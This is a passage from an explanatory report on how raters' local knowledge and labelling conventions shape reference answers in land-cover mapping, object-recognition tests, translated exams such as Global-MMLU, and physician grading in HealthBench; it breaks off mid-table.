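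A harder task gave a different result. *Comparing the Quality of Crowdsourced Data Contributed by Expert and Non-Experts* (See, Comber and colleagues, 2013) analysed a 2011 competition on Geo-Wiki, a website where volunteers interpret satellite images. Comber, See and Fritz used data from the same competition. Volunteers chose among ten types of land cover for squares about 1 kilometre across and estimated the "human impact" on each square, meaning how much evidence of human activity they could see.

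Three experts had agreed on the land cover at 299 control locations. In the first batch, volunteers with a background in remote sensing or spatial science were right 69% of the time, and the others 62%. The gap grew in the second batch (72% against 62%) and again in the third (85% against 66%), which consisted of farmland in sharper images. The two groups judged human impact about equally well.

Some of the gap may come from shared conventions. The volunteers who scored best had the same kind of training as the people who wrote the answer key, and the line between "cultivated" land and a "mosaic" of cultivated and natural vegetation is partly a convention.

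These experts were generalists, but their skill in reading images mattered more than being close to the site. Comber, See and Fritz estimate that experts' odds of being right were 1.66 times those of non-experts. If the odds fall by 2% per 1,000 kilometres, a volunteer would have to be about 25,000 kilometres from the site to lose that much, which is farther than any two points on Earth are from each other.

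The difference between the two tasks probably explains why training helped in one and not the other. In Cropland Capture, players gave one of three answers, typically in less than 3 seconds. The median time in the 2011 competition was 55 seconds, so knowledge of any kind could make more of a difference.

### Living nearby and knowing the land

These studies tested people who lived nearby, without selecting them for knowledge of how the land is used. The contextual expert on a Welsh hillside is someone who grazes animals there or advises people who do. The pasture test defined "nearby" so loosely that someone in central London counted as local to a sheep farm in Wales. Salk and colleagues acknowledge that rural residents might have done better, but they had too little data to check. Comber, See and Fritz point out that distance is a poor measure of experience, since people may regularly visit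 places far from home.

The studies also included few people from Africa. Salk and colleagues report substantial participation from Asia and Latin America but not from Africa, and none of the volunteers in the 2011 competition whose country is known lived there. Anyone can probably recognise the large, regular fields of mechanised farming, but Salk and colleagues raise the possibility that people from regions of small-scale farming are better at spotting small plots. Their results are therefore weak evidence about who should label a smallholding in Mali, the sort of land that makes the African map comparison difficult.

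Local people have done clearly better at some narrower tasks. Salk and colleagues cite a study from western Kenya in which local volunteers classified roads with 92% accuracy, compared with 68% for professional surveyors. In another study they cite, people mapping Kathmandu remotely missed around 10% of the buildings.

The closest thing to a direct comparison for cropland is *Conflation of expert and crowd reference data to validate global binary thematic maps* by Waldner, Schucknecht and colleagues (2019). Experts with regional knowledge and a crowd of volunteers both interpreted images of more than 4,000 sites. In a poster about the work, Waldner and colleagues report overall agreement of 98%, but a "producers' accuracy" (another name for recall) of only 0.76. If that figure is for cropland, as seems likely, the crowd missed about a quarter of the sites that the experts considered farmed.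 That gap is much bigger than any in the home-country comparisons. But the experts had professional training as well as regional knowledge, so either could explain the gap.

A rater's nationality can also matter for reasons unrelated to distance. Comber, Mooney and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing*, compared how volunteers from one country, disguised as "Gondor", and volunteers from everywhere else labelled points in North and South America. The Gondor group labelled 18% of its points shrub and 11% crops, while the others labelled 8% shrub and 21% crops. Experts and non-experts differed much less. There were no reference answers to show which group was right, and some of the difference may exist because much of the Gondor data came from a separate campaign. But if the gap is real, it probably reflects different ideas of what "shrub" means, and recruiting raters who live closer to the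 sites wouldn't necessarily fix that.

### Reading an image and visiting the field

In the pasture test, living in Britain or Ireland made almost no difference to the answers, but a look from the road overturned the majority's answers. A rater who knows a valley can say what a green square there usually is, but not what a particular square contains if the image doesn't show it and they have never visited that spot.

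Developers mostly use images anyway, because field surveys are expensive and some sites are hard to reach. *Lessons learned in developing reference data sets with the contribution of citizens*, by See, Laso Bayas and colleagues (2022), says that image interpretation can produce data comparable in quality to field data. It cites a study of landscape change in national parks in the Pacific Northwest, and telling a hay meadow from a pasture may be harder. It also reports that the team's own experts sometimes misread images. In later Geo-Wiki campaigns, volunteers could challenge the reference answer for an image. Most challenges failed, but the successful ones led to corrections in the answer key. A volunteer who happened to know the place could therefore get the key corrected, which Cropland Capture did not allow.

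Studies from 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have changed the evidence on local familiarity, which still comes mainly from volunteers who took part between 2011 and 2014. Lesiv (2025) describes a global set of more than 16.5 million land cover records that experts made by interpreting very sharp images. Mughees and colleagues also used only images to check the official US crop map. A more useful test would give the same images to farmers from the area, townspeople from the same country and trained interpreters abroad, and then check their labels by visiting the fields.

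## How the right label for an image changes from place to place

Anyone would call a pasture in Wales a pasture, but two careful people can both know what a household object is for and still call it by different names. An image recogniser may therefore do worse abroad because objects look different there, because some categories are more common (label shift), or because the label covers different things (a form of concept shift). In the last case, the score also depends on whose use of the word went into the answer key.

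### Six recognisers and 264 homes

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six object recognisers on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. A team of photographers took the pictures to show how people live at different incomes, and each picture has a heading such as "soaps", "toilets" or "refrigerators". Five recognisers were the February 2019 versions of commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a model trained on public data.

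DeVries and colleagues removed abstract headings such as "most loved item" from the collection's original 135, which left 117 headings and 20,455 images. They kept "nicest shoes" and "favorite home decoration", although only the household knows which of its shoes are the nicest.

The photographers' headings served as reference answers. Separate annotators, all in the United States, looked at the photograph, the heading and a recogniser's five top guesses, and decided whether any guess matched. DeVries and colleagues acknowledge that using only US annotators may bias the results, but say that qualitative checks suggest the effect is very small.

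Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower in homes with less than 50 dollars a month than in homes with more than 3,500. It was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Accuracy also rose with income within India, so the country isn't the whole explanation. (These recognisers are long out of date, and their scores say nothing about how well current models would do.)

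DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to objects that look different or appear in unusual settings. Their best example is a bar of soap from a home in Nepal, which all six recognisers identified as food, including cheese, a burger and turmeric. Label shift may also have contributed. The income brackets had similar numbers of images, but they don't report equalising the mix of headings, and poorer homes presumably supplied fewer pictures of items such as dishwashers.

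### When the refrigerator is a pot

Some Dollar Street headings describe what an object is for rather than what it is. DeVries and colleagues note that "refrigerator" images from poorer homes can show pots and pans used to keep things cool.

Suppose a photographer asks a family to show its refrigerator, and the family points to a pot. The photographer labels the picture "refrigerator". A rater abroad who sees only the picture would label it "pot", and so would the image recogniser being tested. The recogniser is therefore wrong if the photographer's label is the reference answer, but right if the rater's label is.

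Pictures of pots labelled "refrigerator" can create a large gap between a recogniser's scores for richer and poorer homes. Suppose a test has 50 pictures labelled "refrigerator" from richer homes, all showing electric refrigerators, and 50 from poorer homes, 20 of which show pots. If the recogniser identifies 90% of the electric refrigerators in both groups and calls every pot a pot, it scores 90% for the richer homes and 54% for the poorer ones.

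| Answer key | Reference answer for a pot | Accuracy, richer homes | Accuracy, poorer homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer's labels | Refrigerator | 90% | 54% |
| Distant rater's labels | Pot | 90% | 94% |
| Pots left out | None | 90% | 90% |

The recogniser's answers are the same in every row. Only the developer's handling of the 20 pots determines whether it has a 36-point gap, no gap or a slight advantage in poorer homes.

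The right answer key depends on the purpose of the test. For Dollar Street, which exists to compare how people live, the photographer's label is better because it records how this family keeps its food cold. An app that describes a kitchen to a blind person should probably say "pot". The annotators in the 2019 test saw both the photograph and the heading "refrigerator", so some might have accepted "pot" because of the photograph while others rejected it because of the heading.

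Anyone who picked up the Nepalese soap would agree that it was soap, but handling the pot wouldn't settle whether it counts as a refrigerator. The formal definition of concept shift doesn't distinguish between these cases. If pictures like the one from Nepal usually show cheese in London and soap in Nepal, the correct label for the same picture has changed, even though nobody disagrees about what soap is. The distinction matters in practice because a second photograph would help with the soap, while labeling the pot requires a written definition of "refrigerator".

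Weddings differ from place to place mostly in how they look. DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for "wedding" in English and in Hindi and got visibly different pictures. People in India and elsewhere would call both events weddings, so a recogniser that fails on the Indian pictures was probably just trained on too few of them.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy into parts

Differences in how often each category appears are the easiest to check. A developer can measure accuracy for each category abroad, then average the results using the mix of categories at home. If the accuracy gap between home and abroad disappears, those differences explain it.

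A method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, goes further and separates changes in the pictures from changes in how pictures relate to labels. It does this by comparing the two places on the kinds of picture that both have in common. Suppose a recogniser has to identify stoves, and the pictures fall into three types:

| Type of picture | Share at home | Share abroad | Share in common set | Error rate at home | Error rate abroad |
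|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size cooker | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Single burner | 20% | 40% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| Open fire | 0% | 40% | 0% | None to test | 60% |

To build the common set, take the smaller of the two shares for each type (20%, 20% and 0%) and scale them up to 100%. This is one of several choices that Cai and colleagues describe. The overall error rate is 9% at home and 43% abroad, so the recogniser loses 34 points. With P for home, Q for abroad, S for the common set and R for the error rate on each type, the loss splits like this:

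E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

34 = (15 − 9) + (25 − 15) + (43 − 25) = 6 + 10 + 18

The first 6 points arise because hard but familiar pictures carry more weight in the common set than at home. The middle 10 come from pictures of single burners that look the same in both places but produce more errors abroad, so changes in the pictures can't explain them. The last 18 come mostly from open fires, which never appeared in the recogniser's pictures from home.

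Real photographs aren't sorted into types, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to guess whether an image is from home or abroad. They treat images it can't place confidently as common to both. Using the label instead of the image, the same method tests for label shift.

A large middle term often means that a developer needs new labels from the new place. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that such changes are the main cause of lost accuracy across many real datasets. But the calculation doesn't check whether the answer key is right. The middle term could be just as large if a rater abroad had mislabelled some of the single burners. And if the developer's own raters had labelled both sets by their home convention, it could be zero even though local people use the word differently.

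To find that second problem, a developer needs people from both places to label the same pictures. When the two groups agree but the recogniser fails, the pictures are probably just unlike the ones it was trained on. When the groups disagree, the developer can show everyone a second photograph or explain how the household uses the object. If they then agree, the first picture didn't show enough. If they still disagree, they mean different things by the label.

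### Photographs made to order

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built *GeoDE* by choosing 40 categories and paying more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph an example of each. The photographers therefore decided what counted as a house, a toy or anything else on the researchers' list, whereas the designers of most image collections find pictures first and label them afterwards. The researchers worked through a company called Appen, whose staff checked the pictures by hand. The collection has 61,940 images, which cost $1.08 each.

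The researchers wanted categories likely to look different around the world. They used simple models to find promising tags in two earlier collections, one of them Dollar Street, then pruned and merged the tags by hand. A gap in a model's performance between regions is therefore partly a result of the design, and the model might show a smaller gap on an ordinary mix of objects.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, by having it choose a category name for each image. It chose correctly for 85.8% of the European images and 78.7% of the African ones. The researchers had collected roughly equal numbers of images for each category in each region, so label shift can't account for much of that 7-point gap.

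Accuracy varied far more in some categories. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas but 67% of those from East Asia. It recognised over 88% of fences from Europe but 60% of those from Africa. In 31 of the 40 categories, accuracy for at least one region fell outside the range that random variation would usually produce. This was still true of 21 categories under a much stricter threshold, which allowed for testing 40 categories at once.

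Most of this looks like a difference in appearance. Photos of single- and two-burner stoves, for example, came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia. Adding GeoDE images to another model's training set, while keeping the set the same size, cut the gap between Europe and Africa from 7.2 points to 3.3. This experiment can't rule out a difference in meaning, though, because a model trained on local people's labels could also learn how they use a word, as long as the difference is visible in the images.

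CLIP recognised only 37.3% of pictures labelled "dustbin", its worst result, probably because GeoDE also has a category called "waste container". A model that picks "waste container" for an indoor bin is marked wrong, although many people would accept the answer.

A direct way to study appearance is to have people describe how pictures differ. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical examples of each category, looking for sixteen kinds of difference. The typical examples were the images that an existing model had classified correctly with the most confidence, so an object marked as different from them may still be ordinary to people who live where the picture was taken.

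### Land use seen from above

Satellite images also raise the problem of raters labelling places they have never visited. *Functional Map of the World* (2017), a collection of satellite images of sites such as shopping malls and road bridges, drew on existing lists from OpenStreetMap and NATO for its categories. Members of an online crowd called GeoHIVE then checked whether each category was present in the images, and a smaller, trusted crowd drew boxes around the sites.

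*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for testing how well models perform under new conditions, uses 62 of these categories. Models are trained on images from 2002 to 2013, tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored separately for each of five regions. In the original results, the standard model was 32.3% accurate in its worst region. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the worst region is generally Africa, which has fewer training images than any region except Oceania. Models usually do better in Oceania despite having even fewer training images from there, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the low accuracy in Africa.

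In *WILDS*, a model whose training also included images from the test period got 48.6% in its worst region, so much of the loss came from unfamiliar conditions rather than from pictures that are hard to read. The gap between regions appeared only on the later images. If African sites had simply needed different labels from similar-looking sites elsewhere, the model should have done worse on the older African images too. *WILDS* also reports a large label shift between Africa and the other regions, which probably explains part of the gap.

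The crowd's labels may still have been wrong by local standards. The same process produced the labels for training and testing, so the test would not penalize a model for learning a consistent mistake, such as labelling some kind of African market as a car park. Someone who knows the sites would have to check for such mistakes.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports worst-region accuracy on it, leaving out images whose region is given only as "Other".

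### Answers missing from the list

A local expert can't correct an answer key if the right answer isn't among the options. In the satellite collection, the crowd checked for categories the researchers had already chosen, so a site that fits none of them would never get its own label. *GeoAI in resource-constrained environments* (2024) points out that the list emphasises industrial landscapes and doesn't include small-scale farming. SatMAE, a later satellite model, took its land cover categories from the same list, so it also omits small-scale farming.

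Missing categories don't lower a model's score, because sites without a suitable category are left out of it. Suppose that 5 of 100 sites in one district have no suitable category, and a model gets 76 of the other 95 right. In a second district, 30 of 100 sites have no suitable category, and the model gets 56 of the other 70 right. The model scores 80% in both districts, even though it correctly describes 76 of the 100 sites in the first and only 56 in the second.

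GeoDE has a small example of this. At first the contributors sent too few pictures of stoves, so the researchers clarified the word as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". Read literally, that means a family that cooks on charcoal or wood has no stove to photograph. A fixed definition makes the labels comparable, since the same test applies to a stove in Lagos and a stove in Rome. But it also means the collection probably understates how much cooking differs around the world, and a recogniser that fails on charcoal stoves won't lose points for it.

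Language can also narrow the list of labels. DeVries and colleagues point out that researchers usually build image collections by searching for English words, and that some clothes, events and household items have no English name. Hiring local raters after the list is final won't add the missing items. A developer would have to ask local people what the categories should be, or at least let raters write in an answer and count how often they do so in each place.

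### Newer models

The measurements above date from 2019 to 2023, and current vision-language models (systems that take both images and text) would probably score much higher on the same pictures. It is less clear how much of the regional gap remains. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) states that these models are less accurate on images from lower-income regions, and *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) says that popular models like CLIP perform worse as income falls. Both papers present this as background from earlier research, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

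A new test on Dollar Street would also use its labels. A better model might be more likely to call the cooling pot a pot, and that answer would still count as wrong under the photographers' labels.

### Pregnancy risk in three countries

The same question arises with medical records. Li et al. (2026) combined several bad pregnancy outcomes into one label and studied models that predict it. The label applied to 10.4% of records in Sweden, 16.3% in Singapore and 21.9% in Chile.

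Suppose first that this is pure label shift, meaning that the affected women have similar records in every country but are more common in Chile. A developer could then adapt a Swedish model by multiplying each woman's predicted odds by about 2.4, because the odds of a bad outcome are 0.104/0.896 = 0.116 in Sweden and 0.219/0.781 = 0.280 in Chile. A Swedish risk of 10% would become a Chilean risk of about 21%.

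The correction would be wrong if Chilean hospitals recorded complications more thoroughly or defined one of them more broadly. Some pregnancies would then get the label in Chile that wouldn't get it in Sweden, and the higher figure would partly reflect record-keeping. The samples may also differ. There are 727,354 Swedish records but only 5,934 Chilean ones, and the Chilean records might come from hospitals that see harder cases. The percentages can't distinguish these explanations, but midwives or doctors from both countries could begin to do so by independently coding the same few hundred records.

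## Finding the exam questions that depend on local knowledge

The correct answer to a question about a shopper's legal rights may vary by country, unlike the answer to a long division problem. Local experts are expensive, so a developer has to work out which questions need one before hiring any. Translated exams are a good case for studying this step because translators normally leave the reference answers unchanged.

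Developers often translate MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) checked how much of MMLU depends on knowledge of particular places.

### How annotators marked the questions

The researchers drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and recruited 200 paid and volunteer annotators to read them in English. The annotators tagged a question if they thought a correct answer required cultural knowledge (such as the meaning of coloured powder at the Hindu festival of Holi), geographic knowledge (such as a region's landmarks or laws) or knowledge of a dialect (such as "boot" for the trunk of a car). At least three people read each question, and a tag counted if at least half of them chose it. Questions with at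 least one such tag went into the "culturally sensitive" group.

That group has 792 questions, or 28% of the sample. Most of the cultural tags were for Western culture (86.5%), and most of the regional tags were for North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). Annotators marked 442 of the 650 humanities questions but only 19 of the 350 medical ones, and none in the subject called clinical knowledge. They may have missed some there, because treatment guidelines differ between countries and a reader without medical training wouldn't know which questions depend on them.

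A marked question can still have the same correct answer in every country. One asks for the name of a prehistoric stone-tool tradition in the Arctic, and the answer is the same in Estonia as in Alaska. Annotators also had instructions to count philosophical concepts as cultural, although a philosophy student in Seoul learns much the same definition of a logical fallacy as one in Boston. Such questions may be a poor choice for an Estonian or Korean exam, but their reference answers are still correct. The share of reference answers that are wrong in another country is therefore probably well below 28%. To find these answers, a developer would have to ask annotators whether the correct answer would change.

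### A question about American sales law

One of the marked questions, from a professional accounting exam, is about the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law whose sales rules nearly every US state has adopted. It asks when a seller implicitly promises that goods are fit for a buyer's particular purpose. In the correct option, the seller knows both the purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgement to choose suitable goods.

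Suppose a translator puts this into flawless Estonian and keeps the reference to the UCC. The reference answer is still true of American law, but it doesn't apply to a customer in Tallinn whose new pump can't drain her cellar, so a model could be marked correct for giving her bad advice.

If the translator writes "under sales law" instead, because few Estonian readers have heard of the UCC, the question seems to be about Estonian law and the reference answer is wrong. The test under European Union rules on consumer sales is whether the customer told the seller about the purpose and the seller accepted it, and none of the four options describes that test. The question therefore gives the point to a model that assumes American law and leaves one that applies Estonian law with no correct option to choose.

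Checking the translation wouldn't reveal either problem. For Global-MMLU, the translated exam that Singh and colleagues released, native speakers compared machine translations with the English originals and corrected the wording. Paid reviewers edited 38.5% of the questions assigned to them in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Those edits make a question match the English, but somebody who knows Estonian law would have to rewrite the options and choose a new answer.

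### Model rankings on marked and unmarked questions

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, then again on the marked and unmarked questions separately. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the unmarked questions, compared with 5.7 on the marked ones. They concluded that the marked questions distort rankings and recommended reporting scores for the two groups separately.

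The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Unmarked questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them can't differ much from the overall one. The two groups also cover different subjects, since humanities account for 56% of the marked questions and 10% of the unmarked ones. Singh and colleagues found larger changes on marked questions in a smaller test with 200 questions of each kind and a more even mix of subjects.

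Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, compared the two groups directly, using about 740 questions of each kind in most languages, and found little difference. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The version of tau used here also adjusts for ties. The 29 models form 406 pairs. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.94, which means that at least 95% of pairs came out in the same order on marked and unmarked questions. But the models ranged from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters, and almost any exam would rank the largest above the smallest. Closely matched models could change order more often.

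### Translated MMLU against native exams

*Gold vs. Translation* mainly examines whether a translated exam can substitute for one written locally. Thellmann and colleagues compared MMLU, machine-translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages, with seven question sets that people wrote in those languages.

| Native test | Questions | Labelled culturally sensitive | Agreement with translated MMLU (τ) | Evidence that translated MMLU adds information |
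|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | Marginal |
| Other Estonian exam questions | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | Marginal |
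| Facts about Sweden | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | None |

The last column accounts for the fact that strong models do well on almost everything. Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved. The share of variation explained rose from 85.6% to 98.4% for the Swedish exams and from 35.3% to 38.8% for the facts about Sweden, where chance could easily produce the improvement. They called a result robust only if it also held up under resampling and after removing each of the 17 model families in turn.

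Translated MMLU worked best where the native test covered similar school or professional subjects. The share of local questions alone doesn't explain the results, since the Norwegian quizzes are mostly local and still gave a robust result. The test of facts about Sweden is the only one without multiple-choice options, so its weak result could come from the format as well as the content.

High agreement doesn't show that the translated reference answers are correct. If 5% of them were wrong in Sweden, most models would probably lose a similar number of points and keep their places in the ranking. A developer can therefore use a translated exam with some confidence to choose between models, but not to decide whether the best one knows enough about Sweden to be useful there.

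### GPT-5.2 as an annotator

The native tests contain almost 8,500 questions, so Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, label them. They calibrated its instructions on 400 Global-MMLU questions, each with three to eight human votes on what kind of knowledge it needed. They used the most common vote for each question. If "none" tied with one kind of knowledge, they chose that kind, and they dropped nine questions with more complicated ties. Of the 391 questions left, 226 needed no special knowledge, 114 needed regional knowledge, 48 cultural and 3 dialect.

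The result depends on how the votes are counted. Global-MMLU has a separate yes-or-no label for cultural sensitivity, which is "no" only if more than half of the annotators voted "none". If two out of four vote "none", one "cultural" and one "regional", "none" is the most common vote but the question still counts as culturally sensitive. Splits of this kind account for 26 of the 391 questions.

Thellmann and colleagues used 174 of the questions to refine the instructions and kept 217 for testing. At first GPT-5.2 often failed to recognise terms such as "consequentialism" and "virtue ethics" as Western. It also overlooked signs of an American setting, such as inches and dollars, and idioms such as "blue-collar". It sometimes made the opposite mistake and marked a question as local because a historical passage mentioned a country.

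The final instructions described these cases explicitly, but GPT-5.2 still found only 61.7% of the culturally sensitive ones among the 217 questions it hadn't seen. In a sample of 500 questions from the native tests, each labelled by three professional annotators who were native speakers, it found 96.2% of the culturally sensitive questions. Most of its mistakes there were false alarms (35, against 12 misses).

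A likely reason is that both people and models can treat their own local knowledge as general. An American who has always measured in feet has little reason to think of feet as local. English-language text, which presumably makes up most of a model's training data, rarely describes virtue ethics as a Western tradition. By contrast, a question about the Danish parliament is explicitly about Denmark.

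Thellmann and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and there are others. Questions from a citizenship test probably contain more obvious clues than questions from MMLU. Some of the early misses may also reflect an unfamiliar convention, since Global-MMLU's human annotators had been told to count philosophy and imperial units as local. But that instruction suggests that Singh and colleagues expected people to overlook such things too.

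Human labels are also imperfect. The three Norwegian annotators all agreed on only 65% of their questions. The Danish annotators all agreed on 84%, but their kappa was only 0.25 because 277 of their 300 votes were "culturally sensitive". Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, was 0.88.

If GPT-5.2 labelled all 2,850 of the original questions as accurately as the 217, it would miss about 300 of the 792 marked ones and raise about 320 false alarms. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary review, whereas a miss can leave a wrong answer in the key. It therefore makes sense to review any question that even one annotator marks, especially since the only annotator who knows that the law differs in Estonia can easily be outvoted. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, also let native speakers answer "unsure", which gives a developer another reason to review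 a question. A more direct check is to have specialists in the target country answer the translated questions without seeing the key, and to review any question where their answers differ from it.

### Translation, adaptation and native authorship

Once a developer knows which questions are local, there are three ways to produce an exam for another country.

| Method | Work needed | Comparing scores between languages |
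|---|---|---|
| Translation | A translator, and ideally a native speaker to check the wording | Easiest, because the questions are the same, though bad translations can lower scores |
| Local adaptation | A translator, plus a local expert to replace references and answers | Possible for the unchanged questions, but the others may become easier or harder |
| Native authorship | Local writers, reviewers and people to test the questions | Hardest, because both the content and the difficulty differ |

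Translation is common largely because native questions are expensive to collect, as *PluraMath* (2026), a multilingual test of mathematical reasoning, points out. It suits mathematics well because the answers don't depend on the country, but the wording still needs checking. In *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) looked at MMLU questions that ChatGPT answered differently in English and Spanish, and traced a significant fraction of the failures to mistranslation. They recommended at least revising the translations, and preferably having experts adapt the questions. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that translation errors lower scores even after allowing for faults in the English originals.

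*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) shows how much work native authorship takes. It contains 500 questions in each of 31 languages, based on popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators first rated each topic on a five-point scale for how local it was. Native speakers then wrote a pilot batch of 50 questions per language before the main set. Reviewers from a different company checked the questions, and two more people answered each one, so every question needed at least four people after the topic was chosen.

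They also had people translate the English questions into the other 30 languages. For a given model and language, scores on native and translated questions differed by as much as 22 points, but the 11 models, all now superseded, ranked in the same order on both sets. Like the Nordic and Baltic results, this suggests that translated questions are adequate for comparing models but poor for measuring how well a model serves a particular country.

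Native scores can also be hard to interpret. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages, well above what its limited presence in training data would suggest. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions. They also admit that they are less likely to notice mistakes in languages they can't read. Their scoring program once failed to remove Urdu punctuation, and they noticed only because some scores looked suspiciously low.

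It is less clear whether native exams better predict which models people like. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared exam scores with votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between chatbots' answers. Scores on a native Chinese exam correlated at 0.68 with the votes, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two Chinese translations of MMLU. But *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a negative correlation for INCLUDE, the natively written collection that supplied the Lithuanian questions and the smaller Estonian set above. Votes are a doubtful standard here anyway, because users can prefer a fluent answer that gets the local law wrong.

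For most exams, the best value is probably to translate the mathematics, have a local expert adapt questions such as the one about sales law, and report the results separately. Somebody in Estonia still has to write questions on anything the original exam never covered, such as Estonian tenancy law. *MSQA* (2026) takes this approach, drawing every question from local sources and giving each a single verifiable answer. It has 1,064 questions for 11 language groups, fewer than 100 per group on average.

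## Physicians who disagree about the same chatbot answer

A chatbot's reply to a patient can be right about the drug and still leave out an important warning, so developers often score such replies against a list of criteria written by physicians instead of a single reference answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is a large test of this kind. OpenAI also published tens of thousands of judgements by physicians on whether particular replies met the criteria, and the physicians often disagreed about the same reply.

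### From criteria to a score

The 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes it. A language model generated most of the 5,000 conversations. OpenAI filtered them for realism, and physicians then wrote criteria for judging the next reply in each. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Several physicians also validated 34 "consensus criteria", which apply to many conversations and cover critical behaviours such as sending emergency patients to hospital.

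Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test's code, illustrates the scoring with an invented conversation. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin but that she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Reply A comes from that example. Reply B, added here for comparison, doesn't address her fear of needles and includes a made-up medical detail.

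| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 | Met | Met |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 | Met | Met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends asking a professional about doses | 4 | Met | Met |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Is too technical | −2 | Not met | Not met |
| Total | | 22 | 8 |

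For each criterion, an AI judge reads the conversation and decides whether the reply meets it. In OpenAI's version, the judge is the company's own model GPT-4.1. A reply's score is its total points divided by the points available for good behaviour, so reply A gets 22/22 = 1 and reply B gets 8/22 = 0.36. A model's overall score is the average across conversations.

Reply A addresses the fear of needles by saying that modern insulin pens have very fine needles and that the healthcare team can teach her to inject. One physician might accept that, while another might say it does little for someone with a real phobia. If the second physician is right, the score falls from 1 to 16/22, or 0.73.

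### How often physicians split

To find out whether GPT-4.1 could judge replies in place of physicians, OpenAI had physicians apply the consensus criteria. The public file contains 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) used this file to study why the physicians disagreed. They were split on 22.5% of the cases.

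That is a lot of disagreement, given that they said "met" 77% of the time on average. Two physicians who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases, so the actual disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers to clinical questions were correct, and their average kappa was 0.61. Judging whether an answer is correct may be easier than judging whether it meets a general criterion.

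A case counts as split if even one physician differs from the rest, so Borgohain and Mariathas also calculated the share of pairs of physicians who disagree:

D = 2 × (number saying "met") × (number saying "not met") / (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of physicians who judged the case. If five physicians split three to two, D = 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4) = 0.6, because six of the ten possible pairs disagree. A four-to-one split gives 0.4. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, and with two, D can only be 0 or 1. Most of the splits are therefore one against one, with no majority to suggest who was right.

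The 22.5% may also be too high for HealthBench as a whole, because it covers only the consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, 85% of which were written for a particular conversation. Those are usually more concrete than the consensus criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that AI judges were less consistent with each other on general criteria than on specific ones, and the same may be true of physicians.

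### What explains the variation

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition. They coded each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then estimated how much of the variation in these labels was associated with the physician who gave them and how much with the criterion. If some physicians said "met" 95% of the time and others 50%, knowing the physician would help predict the label, and the physician would account for a large share of the variance. If they all said "met" about equally often, that share would be close to zero.

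| Source | Variance | Share of total | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 7 percentage points |
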